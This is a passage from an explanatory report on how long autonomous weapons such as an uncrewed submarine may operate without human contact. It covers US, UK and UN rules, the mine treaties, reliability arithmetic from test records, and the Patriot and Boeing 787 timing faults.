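The invented submarine could easily meet some of these requirements by storing its targeting records and sending them ashore when it surfaces. The supervision requirement is harder to meet. If a weapon only has to be capable of supervision when a link exists, the submarine could pass. If an operator has to be able to intervene throughout an attack, it could not attack between contacts, so on long silent patrols it would have to go unarmed or contact an operator before firing. Liang's account doesn't make clear which of these the Senate text requires, and it mentions no maximum number of hours. The House version would require the Pentagon to update its policy to address many of the same issues, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department.

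After the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, the House and Senate still had to agree on a single text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, legislators will have to start again with a new bill. The Senate provisions might well return in that bill, because they largely follow a proposal by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

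### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working in an initial form by 1 October 2027.

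The command's legal basis is not settled. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress, although the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. The Senate committee's bill includes a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for including it in the final bill looked weak. According to the planners' memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

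The new command could change who decides how long a weapon operates alone. Under the 2023 directive, the armed services design and test weapons and submit them for senior review, while combatant commanders decide how to use them. The new command would have some of the services' powers. In the Senate version, it would also write doctrine, train forces and direct operations through other combatant commands. A regional commander would probably still sign the order that lets the submarine operate alone for 6 hours, but the new command might have tested the submarine and written the guidance that makes 6 hours seem reasonable. The directive already gives the head of US Special Operations Command both kinds of duty.

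## Have states ever agreed fixed time limits for unattended weapons?

States have agreed fixed time limits for mines, but not for autonomous weapons. Under a 1907 treaty, a floating sea mine must become harmless within an hour of leaving its crew's control. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and almost none may still work after 120 days. The American directive on autonomous weapons leaves the number of hours to commanders, and a UN expert group's December 2025 draft sets no fixed limit either.

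### One hour for a floating mine

A contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, military or civilian. Delegates at The Hague in 1907 wrote that they could not ban such mines altogether, so they restricted them in Hague Convention VIII. The text published by the US State Department forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are designed to become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them".

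The hour starts when the crew gives up control, so the rule limits how long a mine is unsupervised rather than its total time in the water. A crew could stay with a floating mine all day, and the hour would begin only when they left. The rule also limits how far a live mine can drift unsupervised. In a current of 0.5 metres a second, a mine drifts 1.8 kilometres in an hour but 43 kilometres in a day.

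Other parts of the same article set limits based on events rather than time. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. For anchored mines that stay in place, the parties promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". If the mines were no longer watched, the parties also had to warn shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. The delegates set a fixed time limit only for drifting mines that nobody controls, which are also the mines most like a submersible on patrol.

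The convention had large gaps. States that did not yet own mines of the required design only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The rules also applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined the convention. According to a legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which sense a ship without touching it. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states do and accept as binding.

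### Thirty days, then 120

The figures for land mines are more precise. They come from the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. The protocol entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. Many states have also banned anti-personnel mines outright under a separate 1997 treaty.

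The protocol's technical annex sets two standards for anti-personnel mines delivered remotely, for example by rocket or aircraft. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it stop working, so that no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, at most 1,000 may remain undestroyed after 30 days, and at most 10 may still work after 120. If exactly 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99 per cent. If only 200 fail, it has to disable at least 190, or 95 per cent. Without a backup, the self-destruct mechanism may fail on at most 10 of the 10,000 mines, or 0.1 per cent.

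Two fairly ordinary mechanisms can therefore meet a demanding standard together, provided they don't fail for the same reason. If one bad circuit board can disable both, testing each mechanism separately would make the mine look safer than it is. The annex also sets no figure for the three months between day 30 and the final deadline, so up to 1,000 mines could stay live for most of that time.

The backup is usually a component that runs out, such as a battery. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a component the mine needs to work. The length of time these mines can physically operate serves as their legal time limit, whereas the invented submarine's endurance and legal limit are separate.

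For anti-personnel mines laid by hand, an army can choose supervision instead of a time limit. The mines need not meet the 30-day and 120-day standards if soldiers monitor a marked area, protect it with fencing or other means that keep civilians out, and clear the mines before leaving. If the mines fire fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees and sit on or above the ground, the army may go without the marked and protected perimeter for up to 72 hours. The mines must then be right beside the unit that laid them, and soldiers must still watch the area.

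If an enemy attack drives the soldiers away, the protocol excuses them from monitoring and clearing the mines for as long as they cannot do so. The mines may then stay live indefinitely because they have no self-destruct timer. A drone whose safety depends on a radio link has the same weakness when an enemy jams the link, unless its designers have added a limit that works without the link.

States could not agree on a fixed time limit for every kind of mine. A remotely delivered anti-vehicle mine must have a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the backup should disable the mine when it no longer serves its military purpose. The "active life" of these mines was one of the two most controversial issues in later talks, according to a coordinator's paper in the archive of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The protocol also excludes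 anti-ship mines at sea, so a modern mine that lies on the seabed and detects ships by their sound has no fixed time limit under either treaty.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The most useful idea in the land-mine rules is to pair a time limit with a maximum failure rate. A commander who orders a weapon to stop attacking at noon also needs to know how often it will fail to stop. The American directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish on time, which could mean one failure in ten or one in a million.

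A navy could apply the two-stage design to the invented submarine by having a software timer disarm the torpedoes at noon and a separate circuit cut their power at 13:00 in case the timer has failed. If the timer fails on one patrol in 100, and the circuit fails on one in 10 of those patrols, the torpedoes stay armed after 13:00 on one patrol in 1,000. Neither device needs a message from shore, so the design works well for a vehicle that radio cannot reach.

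The figure would be harder to check for submarines than for mines, because a navy may own only a dozen submarines of one type. A manufacturer can leave a few thousand identical mines in a field and count how many still work after 120 days, although the annex sets rules for designing and building mines, not for testing them. A navy could bench-test timers and circuits in bulk, but it would miss faults that appear only when they are installed in a submarine.

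The number of days applies less well to weapons that move. A mine stays put, so soldiers can record where they laid it and warn people to keep away. A submarine moving at 1.6 metres a second can travel more than 4,000 kilometres in 30 days. A time limit without an area limit would therefore let it attack in many places that nobody had considered.

A mine also has only one function, so once it can no longer explode, it no longer poses the danger that concerned the negotiators. An uncrewed submarine that shut down completely could drift into a shipping lane, so it has to disarm its weapons while continuing to steer, avoid other vessels and find its way home. A reliable shutdown also does not improve the decisions the submarine makes while armed, so it could still sink a ferry before the time limit, just as a mine can kill a farmer before it self-destructs.

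### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has asked states to write new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its 2021 position recommended limits on how long, over what area and on what scale the weapons may operate, but did not propose a number of hours or kilometres.

The ICRC has also called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans, with restrictions on the rest (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended restricting the targets of these weapons to things that are military objectives by nature, such as warships. That would rule out a bridge that an army is using, since the bridge's status depends on how people use it.

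An autonomous weapon's effects can be predictable on a short mission but not on a long one. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. If the submarine attacks an hour after its last contact, the commander's picture of the area is probably still roughly right. If it attacks four days later, a fishing fleet could have arrived.

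### The draft from the UN expert group

A group of governmental experts under the CCW has tried to draft a text that addresses such concerns, and states have discussed time limits there for some years. The group said in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

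The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures that include limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself.

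The commander of the hypothetical submarine has already limited the target type, the area and the time. Limiting the number of attacks would also limit the damage from a software fault. Such a fault can sink several wrong ships within an hour if the submarine may fire all its torpedoes, but only one if it may attack just once before its next contact, however long it stays silent.

States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A submarine that nobody can contact would fail a strict requirement for remote deactivation, but the "and/or" means that an onboard timer would be enough. Another measure would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. A submarine could not, for example, use what it learned to extend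 its mission or widen its area on its own.

The draft was provisional. These measures also use the word "should", so they would be weaker than its prohibitions even in a binding treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a week of changes. The day before, the chair explained that he had removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing duties, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

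The following week Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. These speeches do not show whether the adopted report kept the December wording on duration.

### The outcome in November 2026

The report then went to a review conference of the CCW's member states, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November. The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

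About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution of a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

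Requiring consensus keeps the main military powers in the talks, and the Hague convention shows what can happen to a treaty when some of the countries at war haven't joined it. But consensus also gives those powers a veto. Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, argued before the conference that the great powers were losing interest in limits and that middle powers should write a code of conduct without waiting for them. As evidence, he noted that only 35 of the 85 countries at an international summit on military AI had signed its final agreement. A voluntary code could include time limits sooner than a treaty could, but it would not bind the states building the most weapons.

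### Why some states prefer judgement to fixed limits

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said that the existing law of war fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It considered human control important but wanted each state to choose the form, and it claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Türkiye took a similar position, according to a United Nations transcript. It said that the group's references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also interpreted the rule on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act by itself, for instance to navigate or protect itself, within limits that a person has authorised.

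A good practical argument for this view is that hours are a poor measure of risk. Suppose the submarine's software wrongly labels one civilian vessel in 1,000 as a warship. In a busy strait, 200 civilian vessels might pass during a 6-hour mission, for an average of 0.2 wrong labels. In an empty stretch of ocean, 5 might pass in 6 days, for an average of 0.005. The short mission is 40 times as risky, yet a worldwide limit of 24 hours would forbid only the long one. Commanders might also treat a legal maximum as normal and use all of it.

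Leaving the time limit to judgement gives outsiders no figure to check, which is also a drawback of the American directive. Outsiders can check a 30-day limit, but they have to rely on the army that laid an anti-vehicle mine to say when it no longer serves its purpose. Austria warned at the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

Judging by context also requires knowing the context, and the submarine's commander cannot know on day 20 how busy the strait will be on day 24. The argument for flexibility is therefore weaker for long patrols without communication than for weapons that people can still reach.

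States could combine the two approaches. A treaty could require commanders to set and record a time limit for every mission, and require weapons to shut down on time with a failure rate of no more than, say, one in 1,000. Commanders could still choose 6 hours in the strait and 6 days in the open ocean. The treaty would set how reliably the weapon must shut down, which depends less on where it operates than the time limit does.

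### The British rules on dependable AI

Britain's main national rules focus on AI, whereas the American directive starts from weapons. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the first part of Joint Service Publication 936, which it calls its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. According to the cover note, the armed forces must adopt the technology "at pace" while assuring Parliament and the public that they are doing so safely.

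According to the summary of *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* in AGORA, an online collection of AI rules, the publication requires the ministry's AI to comply with national and international law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also covers safety, security and assurance, which means giving people justified confidence that a system will work as they intend. The summary mentions no maximum time for unsupervised operation.

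*Principles into Practice*, a British training tool on military ethics, says the principle of understanding requires staff who work with AI to be suitably qualified and experienced, so that they understand how a system behaves and where its limits are. For a long patrol, this should mean that the person who approves five days without contact knows what the testers found out about the submarine, as well as how to operate it. The UK Defence Journal (2025) reported that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the principles.

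The American directive and the British publication have different subjects, so they cover different machines. Only the British publication covers an unarmed submersible that uses AI to map the seabed. The American directive covers a weapon that picks its own targets by simple fixed rules, without AI, but a British officer would have to look elsewhere for rules on it.

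## How can a time limit be derived from test evidence?

A navy can derive a time limit by estimating from its tests how often a system might fail, then finding the longest period over which the chance of failure stays acceptably low. If the hypothetical submarine has spent 1,000 days in trials without a critical failure, the usual calculation supports leaving it unsupervised for about 17 days. This is a way to reason about time limits, and none of the rules described so far prescribes it. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, so it can badly mislead people about faults that depend on how long a machine has been running, such as those in a Patriot missile battery in 1991 and the Boeing 787 airliner.

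### The basic calculation

A critical failure is one that would make it unsafe to leave the submarine unsupervised, such as a flooding hull or a steering fault. Suppose these failures happen at random, at a constant rate of r per day. The chance of getting through t days without one is then exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. At a rate of one failure per 1,000 days, the submarine has a 91 per cent chance of completing a 90-day mission without a critical failure.

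The failure rate r is unknown, but a test record without failures puts an upper bound on it. If T days of testing produce no failures, testers can treat as implausible any r that would have given that result less than a 5 per cent chance. The upper bound is then the rate at which exp(−rT), the chance of no failures, equals 0.05, or about 3/T. A thousand days without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 0.003 failures a day.

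The commander then chooses an acceptable risk. For at least a 95 per cent chance of no critical failure at that rate, exp(−0.003t) must be at least 0.95, so t can be at most about 17 days.

The same steps work in reverse to show how much testing a given mission length requires. For a 90-day mission with a 95 per cent chance of success, r can be at most 0.00057 a day. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 5,300 vehicle-days, or 59 missions of 90 days, without a critical failure. One submarine would need more than 14 years at sea, and a dozen would need more than 14 months each.

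The 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were above the ceiling, a test this long would have produced at least one failure at least 95 per cent of the time. This is easily mistaken for a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the ceiling. Bayesian methods give a probability of that kind, but they need an estimate of the failure rate from before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving vehicles, warns that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

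The limit also depends heavily on the percentages chosen. *Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures* (Kensler, 2014), a guide for US military testers, gives 80 per cent as the standard confidence level in the Department of Defense. The table gives the limits that 1,000 clean vehicle-days would support.

| Required chance of no critical failure | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit at 80% confidence |
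|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 days | 65 days |
| 95% | 17 days | 32 days |
| 99% | 3.4 days | 6.2 days |

The same test record can thus support a time limit anywhere from about 3 to 65 days, depending on the percentages chosen. A navy should set those percentages before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose them to justify almost any patrol length it already wanted.

American defence programmes already use this kind of arithmetic to check whether equipment meets its reliability requirement. Kensler describes a popular rule of thumb, in which testers run a system for three times the required average time between failures and pass it if it fails no more than once. A drone that must average 100 hours between failures, for example, would get a 300-hour test. Passing would not justify sending the drone out alone for 100 hours, because a drone that averages exactly 100 hours between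 failures has only a 37 per cent chance of running that long without a failure. If the commander wants a 95 per cent chance, the limit is about 5 hours.

Short tests also reject good systems. A drone that averages 200 hours between failures, twice the requirement, would pass the 300-hour test only about 56 per cent of the time. Kensler's alternative is a 908-hour test that allows six failures, which the same drone would pass 83 per cent of the time.

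The 59-mission test for the submarine has the same weakness. A submarine with a 99 per cent chance of completing each mission would have only a 55 per cent chance of completing all 59. One failure in 1,000 days of testing cuts the supported limit from 17 days to 11, and a second cuts it to 8. Programme managers therefore have a strong motive to argue that a failure shouldn't count.

### What the records of real gliders support

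Research submersibles give some idea of realistic failure rates. Underwater gliders, small vehicles that move by changing their buoyancy, can stay at sea for months. Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014), in *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, collected records of 205 missions by 12 European laboratories. Technical problems ended 63 of them early, most often leaks, followed by battery and power faults. A deep-diving glider had about a 50 per cent chance of completing 90 days.

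At a constant failure rate, that would give a 95 per cent chance of completing about 7 days. But failures were more frequent at the start, and the rate became nearly constant after roughly the first 15 days. The deep gliders had a 27 per cent chance of ending a mission early within 25 days, and the average failure rate over those 25 days gives a 95 per cent chance of completing only about 4 days.

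Operators can deal with early failures by watching a vehicle for a while before leaving it unsupervised. Brito and colleagues say this works for some propeller-driven submersibles, whose risk falls considerably over the first tens of kilometres. They expect it to help less with gliders, whose failure rate stays fairly steady.

The developers of another glider, the Spray, objected that experienced teams do much better. In *Spray Underwater Glider Operations*, Rudnick, Davis and Sherman (2016) reported 49 critical problems in 297 missions totalling 28,091 days, or 0.64 per year of operation. They estimated that a glider had an 83 per cent chance of completing 100 days without one. At the average rate, a glider has a 95 per cent chance of running for about 29 days without a critical problem. Using the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate reduces this to 23 days.

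The comparison slightly favours the Spray, because those figures leave out missions shorter than five days. Of the 66 short missions, 38 were deliberate tests, and the other 28 were mostly cases where the team saw a problem and brought the glider back. If all 28 counted as critical failures, the limit of 29 days would fall to about 19. But Rudnick and colleagues also counted some problems as critical that did not require immediate recovery. If only a lost glider or a loss of buoyancy control counts, the chance of completing 100 days rises to 95 per cent. The same fleet's record therefore supports a limit of 19, 29 or 100 days, depending on what counts as a failure.

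An armed submarine would need a wider definition of failure, since it could work perfectly as a machine and still attack the wrong ship. The glider records provide no evidence about that risk, and they come from supervised vehicles. A Spray typically surfaces every three to six hours, and its pilots can then send it new commands. Brito and colleagues counted a mission as successful if its operators resolved a problem without ending it early. With nobody in contact, some of those problems might have ended the mission or caused the loss of the vehicle.

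### Why the failure rate may not be constant

The calculation treats 1,000 one-day trials and ten 100-day trials as the same evidence, because both total 1,000 vehicle-days. This is reasonable only if a submarine is no more likely to fail on day 100 than on day 1.

Suppose instead that parts wear, so that the failure rate rises in proportion to the time since the submarine left port. The total risk of a trial then grows with the square of its length. A thousand failure-free one-day trials would support only about 4 days of unsupervised operation, while ten failure-free 100-day trials would support about 41. Both figures again use 95 per cent reliability and confidence, and assume that engineers refurbish the submarine between trials. One-day trials would never reveal a fault that always appears on day 20.

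The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence testing, advises that if a system cannot be repaired in use, its tests should run at least as long as the missions of interest. A submarine at sea is such a system, even if engineers can repair it in port. The study also advises estimating the chance of mission success without automatically assuming a constant failure rate.

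Marine growth on a glider's hull is one example. Rudnick and colleagues found that this fouling, rather than battery life, limited their 100-day missions. It can severely impair a glider's ability to fly through the water, but it builds up gradually, so a one-day test in clean water provides little evidence about it.

The rate can also vary with the surroundings. If 900 of the 1,000 clean days were in calm water and 100 were under ice, the pooled record supports a limit of 17 days, but the days under ice alone support only 1.7. The National Research Council warns against pooling such unlike results, but notes that the Pentagon often does so. It also says that systems commonly look much more reliable in developmental tests than in operational ones, so a limit based mainly on developmental tests will tend to be too long.

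An adversary can deliberately raise the failure rate. If an enemy finds that a certain sound makes the submarine surface, he can play it on every patrol, and the clean record from before the discovery is no longer a guide to the risk. The enemy may have known about the weakness during peacetime trials and saved it for a war.

Shared faults also weaken the evidence. Ten submarines that spend the same 100 days in the same bay produce 1,000 vehicle-days, but they run the same software and face the same weather. A winter storm that would disable one of them might disable all ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a more cautious Bayesian calculation for tests that may not be independent. In its example of self-driving vehicles, it also sets a minimum failure rate above zero, because software that relies on machine learning for such a complex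 task "cannot be expected to be fault-free". A minimum rate caps the permitted time, however many days pass without a failure.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area had not fired. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, the battery had been running for over 100 hours and an error in its timing had grown with every hour.

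The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted this count to seconds to predict where a missile would be next. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so each conversion lost a little precision. The error grew from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours.

The radar looked for a detected missile only inside a small predicted region, called the range gate. The error moved the gate by about 7 metres after one hour, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100 hours, which was the shift at Dhahran. The Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half or more, which happened after about 20 hours.

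The failure-rate calculation would not have protected against this fault. Suppose testers had run the battery 1,000 times for two hours each and it had tracked every target. With 2,000 hours free of failures, the formula would have supported 34 hours of operation, but the battery could not track a Scud after about 20. More short tests would never have revealed the fault, and each additional success would have increased the operating time the formula supported.

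A better method for an accumulating error is to divide the largest tolerable error by the rate at which it grows. The Army could have done this with Israeli data that reached the Patriot project office on 11 February, which showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours, or 2.5 per cent an hour. At that rate, the shift would reach the tolerable limit of 50 per cent after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to work out how long the system could run before it became ineffective, because they assumed that other users weren't running it for 8 hours or more at a time.

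The designers had expected the Patriot to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf, batteries mostly stayed in permanent positions. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. It had also modified the software to correct the error, and the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army didn't run an endurance test until later.

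Following a numerical limit would have required little downtime. Restarting the system reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so a restart every 8 hours would have kept the battery offline for at most 0.3 per cent of the time.

### The Boeing 787's power controls

The second case ended better because laboratory testing revealed the fault. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator, described it in a directive in the Federal Register (2015). Each generator on the 787 had a control unit with a software counter. After 248 days of continuous power, the counter would overflow (pass the largest number it could hold), and the unit would go into a "failsafe" mode.

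If a crew had switched on the aircraft's four main control units at the same time, all four would have gone into failsafe mode together, cutting off all alternating-current power. The directive warned that this could happen in any phase of flight and lead to loss of control.

Extra control units, like the backup mechanism in a land mine, help only if they don't fail for the same reason. These four shared the same counter design, so if switched on together, they would reach 248 days together. Switching them on a week apart would have separated the failures. A navy could create the same problem across a fleet by starting the computers of ten identical submarines on the same morning.

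The directive required airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, a time limit with a margin of just over half. The job took about an hour and cost an estimated $85 in labour. Three years later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software that ended the need for regular power-downs.

As with the Patriot, any number of short runs would have failed to reveal the fault. An airline fleet that switched off its power every month could collect a million days without a failure, and no aircraft would ever reach day 248. The formula would then support a time limit of more than 17,000 days, or about 47 years. Testers could find the fault in minutes by setting the counter close to its maximum and letting it overflow, but they would first have to suspect the counter.

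Other parts of the same aircraft had shorter limits. The FAA ordered repeated restarts in 2016 after a report that all three flight control modules might reset together after 22 days of continuous power. In 2020 it found that a check for out-of-date data might stop working after 51 days. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), this failure could combine with a failed network switch to show both pilots false airspeed or altitude as if it were valid. A run-time monitor, a separate component that checks a system as it operates, can therefore have its own time limit.

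### Choosing and extending the limit

The submarine's time limit should be the shortest of several calculated limits. Suppose its clean test record supports 17 days, its longest trial lasted 12 days, and its position may be off by no more than 20 kilometres. In deep water, an undetected current of 0.1 metres a second would carry it that far in about 2.3 days. The navy should then require a position fix at least every two days. If the submarine can get fixes without surfacing, the next limit is the 12 days of its longest trial. To use all 17 days, the navy would first have to run a longer trial.

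New evidence can justify extending the limit in steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a method for self-driving vehicles, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. Operators begin with a deployment small enough to contain the risk. Failure-free operation then supports a cautious prediction about a limited future period, and confidence in the next stage grows with the evidence.

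With the simpler formula used here, 300 clean vehicle-days would support a limit of about 5 unsupervised days, and every further 58 would add a day. Four submarines at sea together could accumulate those 58 vehicle-days in roughly two weeks. But their runs would last 5 days or less, so nobody would have seen what happens on day 6. The navy could therefore keep a support ship within reach during the first few 6-day runs.

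Clean days from one season might also count towards another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), also on self-driving vehicles, calculates how much they can count, based on the assessor's confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old. Its example is a move from autumn and winter to spring and summer on the same roads. A navy could probably make that argument for a submarine moving from winter storms to calm summer water. The argument is much weaker in the opposite direction, and hard to make at all for a move from peacetime to war.

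### What the system does when its time runs out

Whoever sets a time limit must also specify what the system does when time runs out, and every option has dangers. Navies publish little about what their armed submersibles do then, so the discussion below is inferred from how such vehicles work, with examples from other machines.

Disarming the submarine removes the danger of a late attack and lets it keep sailing. But an enemy who learns the time limit could wait for it to pass and then approach safely. The disarming device also needs an accurate clock, and designers have to test the device for longer than the limit it enforces. A timer with a fault like the one in the 787's data check could stop working before the limit is reached.

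If the submarine heads home instead, it is alone for the whole return journey. A submarine that turns back on day 17, 8 days from port, won't arrive until day 25. The navy must either make it turn back earlier or show separately that the simpler software for going home can be trusted for longer. A large navigation error could also take the submarine through waters its commander meant it to avoid.

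Surfacing gives operators a chance to take over, but it can reveal the submarine's position and may be impossible under ice. A vehicle that surfaces still needs somebody to collect it. Five of the ten gliders lost in Brito and colleagues' survey disappeared in Arctic or Antarctic waters, where opportunities for emergency recovery are few. By contrast, Rudnick and colleagues could often collect a faulty glider near the coast, repair it and send it out again within days.

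A submarine that waits on the seabed or hovers at a fixed depth stays hidden and does little, but it still uses power, and sediment or fishing nets may trap it. Faults that depend on running time keep developing unless the computers switch off. If the submarine is waiting for a message that never arrives, it only delays the decision, so it needs a second deadline and another action to take when that deadline passes.

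A complete shutdown prevents further software mistakes but leaves the vehicle without steering. One Spray glider lost its tail fin, probably to fishing gear, and could no longer steer. It kept drifting and taking measurements until a research ship happened to be in the area, and its mission lasted 375 days. An enemy could capture an armed submarine drifting in the same way.

A restart, which worked for the Patriot, clears errors that build up in memory but does not fix leaks or worn bearings. Its timing matters because a Patriot battery cannot defend anyone during the 60 to 90 seconds it takes to restart. On a submarine, a restart might erase the estimated position unless the software saves it first. The 787's control units went into failsafe mode, which could have cut all main power to an aircraft in flight. Engineers therefore have to test the response to an expired limit in the place where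 it will happen, with the whole system running.

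## What must testing show before a system is sent out alone?

Testing must show that the whole system works acceptably in the conditions it will meet, with the people who will use it, for as long as it will be out of contact. Days at sea without a fault can show that a submarine's hull stays dry and its computers keep running, but an armed submarine must also recognise ships, follow its orders and resist deception. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024 edition), which also defines an autonomous system, gives the procedures for testing these abilities. It lists the kinds of evidence to gather, but testers decide how many hours of it are enough.

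The manual covers operational testing and live fire testing. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and, if it is a weapon, how well it destroys its targets. Testers can start with the AI model alone, then test it inside the complete system, and then test that system with its users in realistic conditions.

### Why testers keep some data secret

The manual calls for two datasets to evaluate the finished model, in addition to the training and validation datasets that developers use to build it. Developers and testers share the test dataset, so that both evaluate the model in the same way. Only the testers have access to the independent test dataset, which has no examples in common with the other three.

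Suppose the developers of the invented submarine's sonar software build 20 versions of a model and test each on the same 100 recordings. Every version labels 90 per cent of sounds correctly in the long run, but some will do better on these recordings by luck. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best will get about 95 right on average. The developers will naturally choose that version and think it makes half as many mistakes as a typical one, but on new recordings it would get about 90 per cent right, like the others. The original recordings can no longer give it a fair score, because the developers used them to choose it.

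The independent dataset also contains examples unlike the training data, and it allows for false or faulty inputs. For the submarine, these might be recordings made under ice or through a damaged microphone. According to the manual, this dataset should grow over time. Adding recordings is sensible because developers find out a little about the hidden ones each time they learn their score and adjust the model.

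### Testing the model alone

The manual permits but does not require tests of the model as a standalone component. These tests are cheap because testers can replay thousands of recordings ashore instead of going to sea. Three of the basic measures are accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct; precision, the share of reported warships that are warships; and recall, the share of real warships that the model reports.

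Suppose the testers play the model the sounds of 1,000 ships, 10 of which are warships. It reports 9 of the warships, and wrongly reports 10 of the 990 civilian ships as warships. Its accuracy is 98.9 per cent and its recall is 90 per cent, but its precision is only 9 out of 19, or 47 per cent. A submarine that attacked every ship the model reported as a warship would attack more civilian ships than warships. A model that never reported a warship would have slightly better accuracy, 99 per cent.

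Precision also depends on where the submarine goes. If half of the 1,000 ships were warships and the model made mistakes at the same rates, it would correctly identify 450 warships and mistake about 5 civilian ships for warships, for a precision of 99 per cent. A developer who tested the model on equal numbers of each could accurately report that figure, but it would be badly misleading for a patrol through a busy trade route. This supports the manual's advice that test data should represent real operations.

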